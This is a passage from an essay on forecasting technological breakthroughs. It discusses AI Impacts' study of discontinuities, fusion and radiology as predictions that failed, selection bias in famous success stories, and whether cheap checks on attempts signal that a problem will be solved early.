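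Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 program that persuaded many researchers to adopt neural networks, was only a few years ahead of the image recognition trend, which had just two years of earlier data. These results offer limited reassurance because ten years is a very long time in AI. By AI Impacts' rule, the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 in 2024 was a jump of only about one year, far too small to count, yet it changed the minds of people who had said AI progress had plateaued.

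Fifteen of the trends in the study had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change came with a jump. Grace concludes that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, but describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, forecasters could use it directly. The fast period can be short, as it was for superconductors. Their temperature record reached about 125 kelvin by 1988, but according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*, the highest temperature without extreme pressure then stayed at about 133 kelvin for more than 30 years.

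### Problems that stayed hard

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. No fusion plant yet supplies electricity to a grid. From about 1970 to the late 1990s, the main measure of performance, which combines a fuel's density, temperature and confinement time, doubled roughly every two years. In 1997 a European machine produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, two thirds of what it needed to break even.

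If this ratio had kept doubling every two years, it would have passed 1 within about 14 months. It did not pass 1 until December 2022, in a different kind of machine that uses lasers. The fuel released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. The old trend ended largely because the next step needed a much larger machine. Governments are still building one, ITER, in France and do not plan to run it on full fusion fuel until 2039. Extending the trend misled forecasters because each further doubling had become more expensive.

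In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI systems did learn to detect many diseases in scans about as well as specialists, at least on selected tests, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and had meant only reading images.

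Hinton predicted what AI could do much better than he predicted its effect on the profession. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, and cheaper readings can raise demand. If a radiologist spends a third of her time reading scans and AI halves that time, she can do the same work in five sixths of the hours. If hospitals then order 20% more scans, they need as many radiologists as before.

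### Why successes cannot give a base rate

Nearly all of these cases are famous because of how they ended. Suppose experts give each of 1,000 hard problems a 2% chance of being solved within five years, and are exactly right on average. About 20 will be solved in that time, each to the experts' surprise. A historian who collects those 20 will conclude that experts are far too pessimistic, even though they made no error. Adding fusion and radiology to the list doesn't remove this bias, because those cases are also famous for their outcomes, in this case spectacular failures.

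AI Impacts acknowledges that it has the same difficulty. AI Impacts (2019) explains that the group gathered about ninety suggestions by asking people on social media for possible jumps and searching for images of abrupt graphs. It followed no formal procedure in choosing among them, and left about fifty unexamined or unfinished. Discover magazine reported that the group also paid for good examples, offering $50 to $500 each. The share of about a third is therefore at best an upper limit on how often technologies in general jump, and it can't be read as the chance that AI will.

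News about AI in mathematics is selective too. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes AI's greatest successes as answers to problems posed by a single mathematician, Paul Erdős, so they may not be typical of mathematics as a whole. Companies also have little reason to announce that their models failed to make progress on a famous conjecture.

A fairer sample would consist of problems chosen before anyone knows how AI will do on them. A group of mathematicians did this in First Proof, a set of ten research problems from many fields. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system in the second round, in 2026, got six or seven essentially right. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, which that system used as its core, got four or five on its own. These results show that AI's ability extends well beyond a few lucky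 problems. But First Proof can't show how often experts are surprised, because that would require them to forecast each result in advance, as participants in forecasting tournaments do.

### Three patterns

The cases suggest three features that might be signs of an early solution: long preparation, easy checks on each attempt, and a recent rise in effort. In the table, an attempt is classed as easy to check if researchers could learn quickly whether it had worked, without building the final product.

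| Problem | Earlier work | Cheap checks | Effort shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | About a century | Yes, in a wind tunnel | Modest |
| Chain reaction | Nine years | Yes, in small test piles | Rose enormously |
| Desert race | Decades | Partly, in test drives | Rose |
| Go | Decades | Yes, by playing | Rose |
| Protein structure | About 50 years | Yes, against known structures | Rose |
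| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 14 months | Yes, by computer | Rose |
| Jacobian conjecture | 87 years | Yes, by algebra | Little on the problem itself |
| *Fusion power* | Over 70 years | No | Rose, then fell |
| *Replacing radiologists* | Decades | No | Rose |

The last two problems, in italics, remain unsolved. They show why a pattern among successes is not enough. Suppose a share s of all problems gets solved within some period. If a feature is present in a share a of the solved problems and a share b of the unsolved ones, then a problem with that feature has a chance of being solved of

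sa / (sa + (1 − s)b).

Famous cases of problems solved sooner than expected can be used to estimate how often such problems have a given feature, but not how often other problems have it. Suppose 10% of problems are solved sooner than expected, and 90% of those have the feature. If 30% of the other problems also have it, a problem with the feature has a 25% chance of being solved sooner than expected. If 90% of the other problems have it, the chance is only 10%, the same as for problems in general, so the feature doesn't help with the forecast.

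Long preparation seems to be of this second kind. Most of the solved problems had it, but so did fusion and most other problems hard enough to be famous. Preparation can also be short, as it was for the chain reaction. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that even physicists did not generally believe in nuclear weapons a few years before the first ones were built. A problem's age is therefore weak evidence of when it will be solved, though preparation may still be necessary, as it was for AlphaFold, which needed measured structures to learn from.

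The evidence better supports the role of easy checks. All of the solved problems had them at least in part, and neither of the unsolved ones did. If two of the nine problems were picked at random, the chance of picking exactly the two without easy checks would be 1 in 36. This figure is less impressive than it appears because the cases were chosen with their outcomes already known.

A plausible reason for the pattern is that progress is faster when researchers can test many attempts quickly. A fusion experiment has a clear result, but building the next machine may take decades, whereas AlphaGo could play millions of games against itself. In early work on flight, Langley crashed the same full-sized aircraft twice, while the Wrights tested hundreds of model wings in a wind tunnel. In AI, checks that a computer can run also provide the feedback that reinforcement learning needs.

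First Proof is a partial exception. Expert graders spent two days on the kind of answers that journals often take half a year to review, and still accepted most of the best system's work. AI can therefore solve some problems whose answers can't be checked automatically, perhaps because skills learned on checkable problems carry over. But people then have to find the good answers among many bad ones, and some wrong answers cost almost $1,000 in computing charges. Fast progress on an automatically marked benchmark is weak evidence that AI will soon be useful where answers take that much work to check.

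Effort increased before most of the solutions, but it is unclear whether the effort led to the progress or signs of progress attracted the effort. Governments spent enormous sums on the chain reaction after fission had shown that it might work. Forecasters can still use such spending as a clue to what informed people believe, but it is unreliable. Fusion research budgets grew quickly in the 1970s, and investors funded AI for radiology throughout the years when Hinton expected it to replace radiologists. Effort can also be hard to see. The Wrights spent about $1,000, while Langley had $50,000 from the War Department. Nobody could have predicted the resolution of the Jacobian conjecture from the number of people working on it, because the new effort had gone into a general-purpose model that Anthropic had released less than six weeks earlier.
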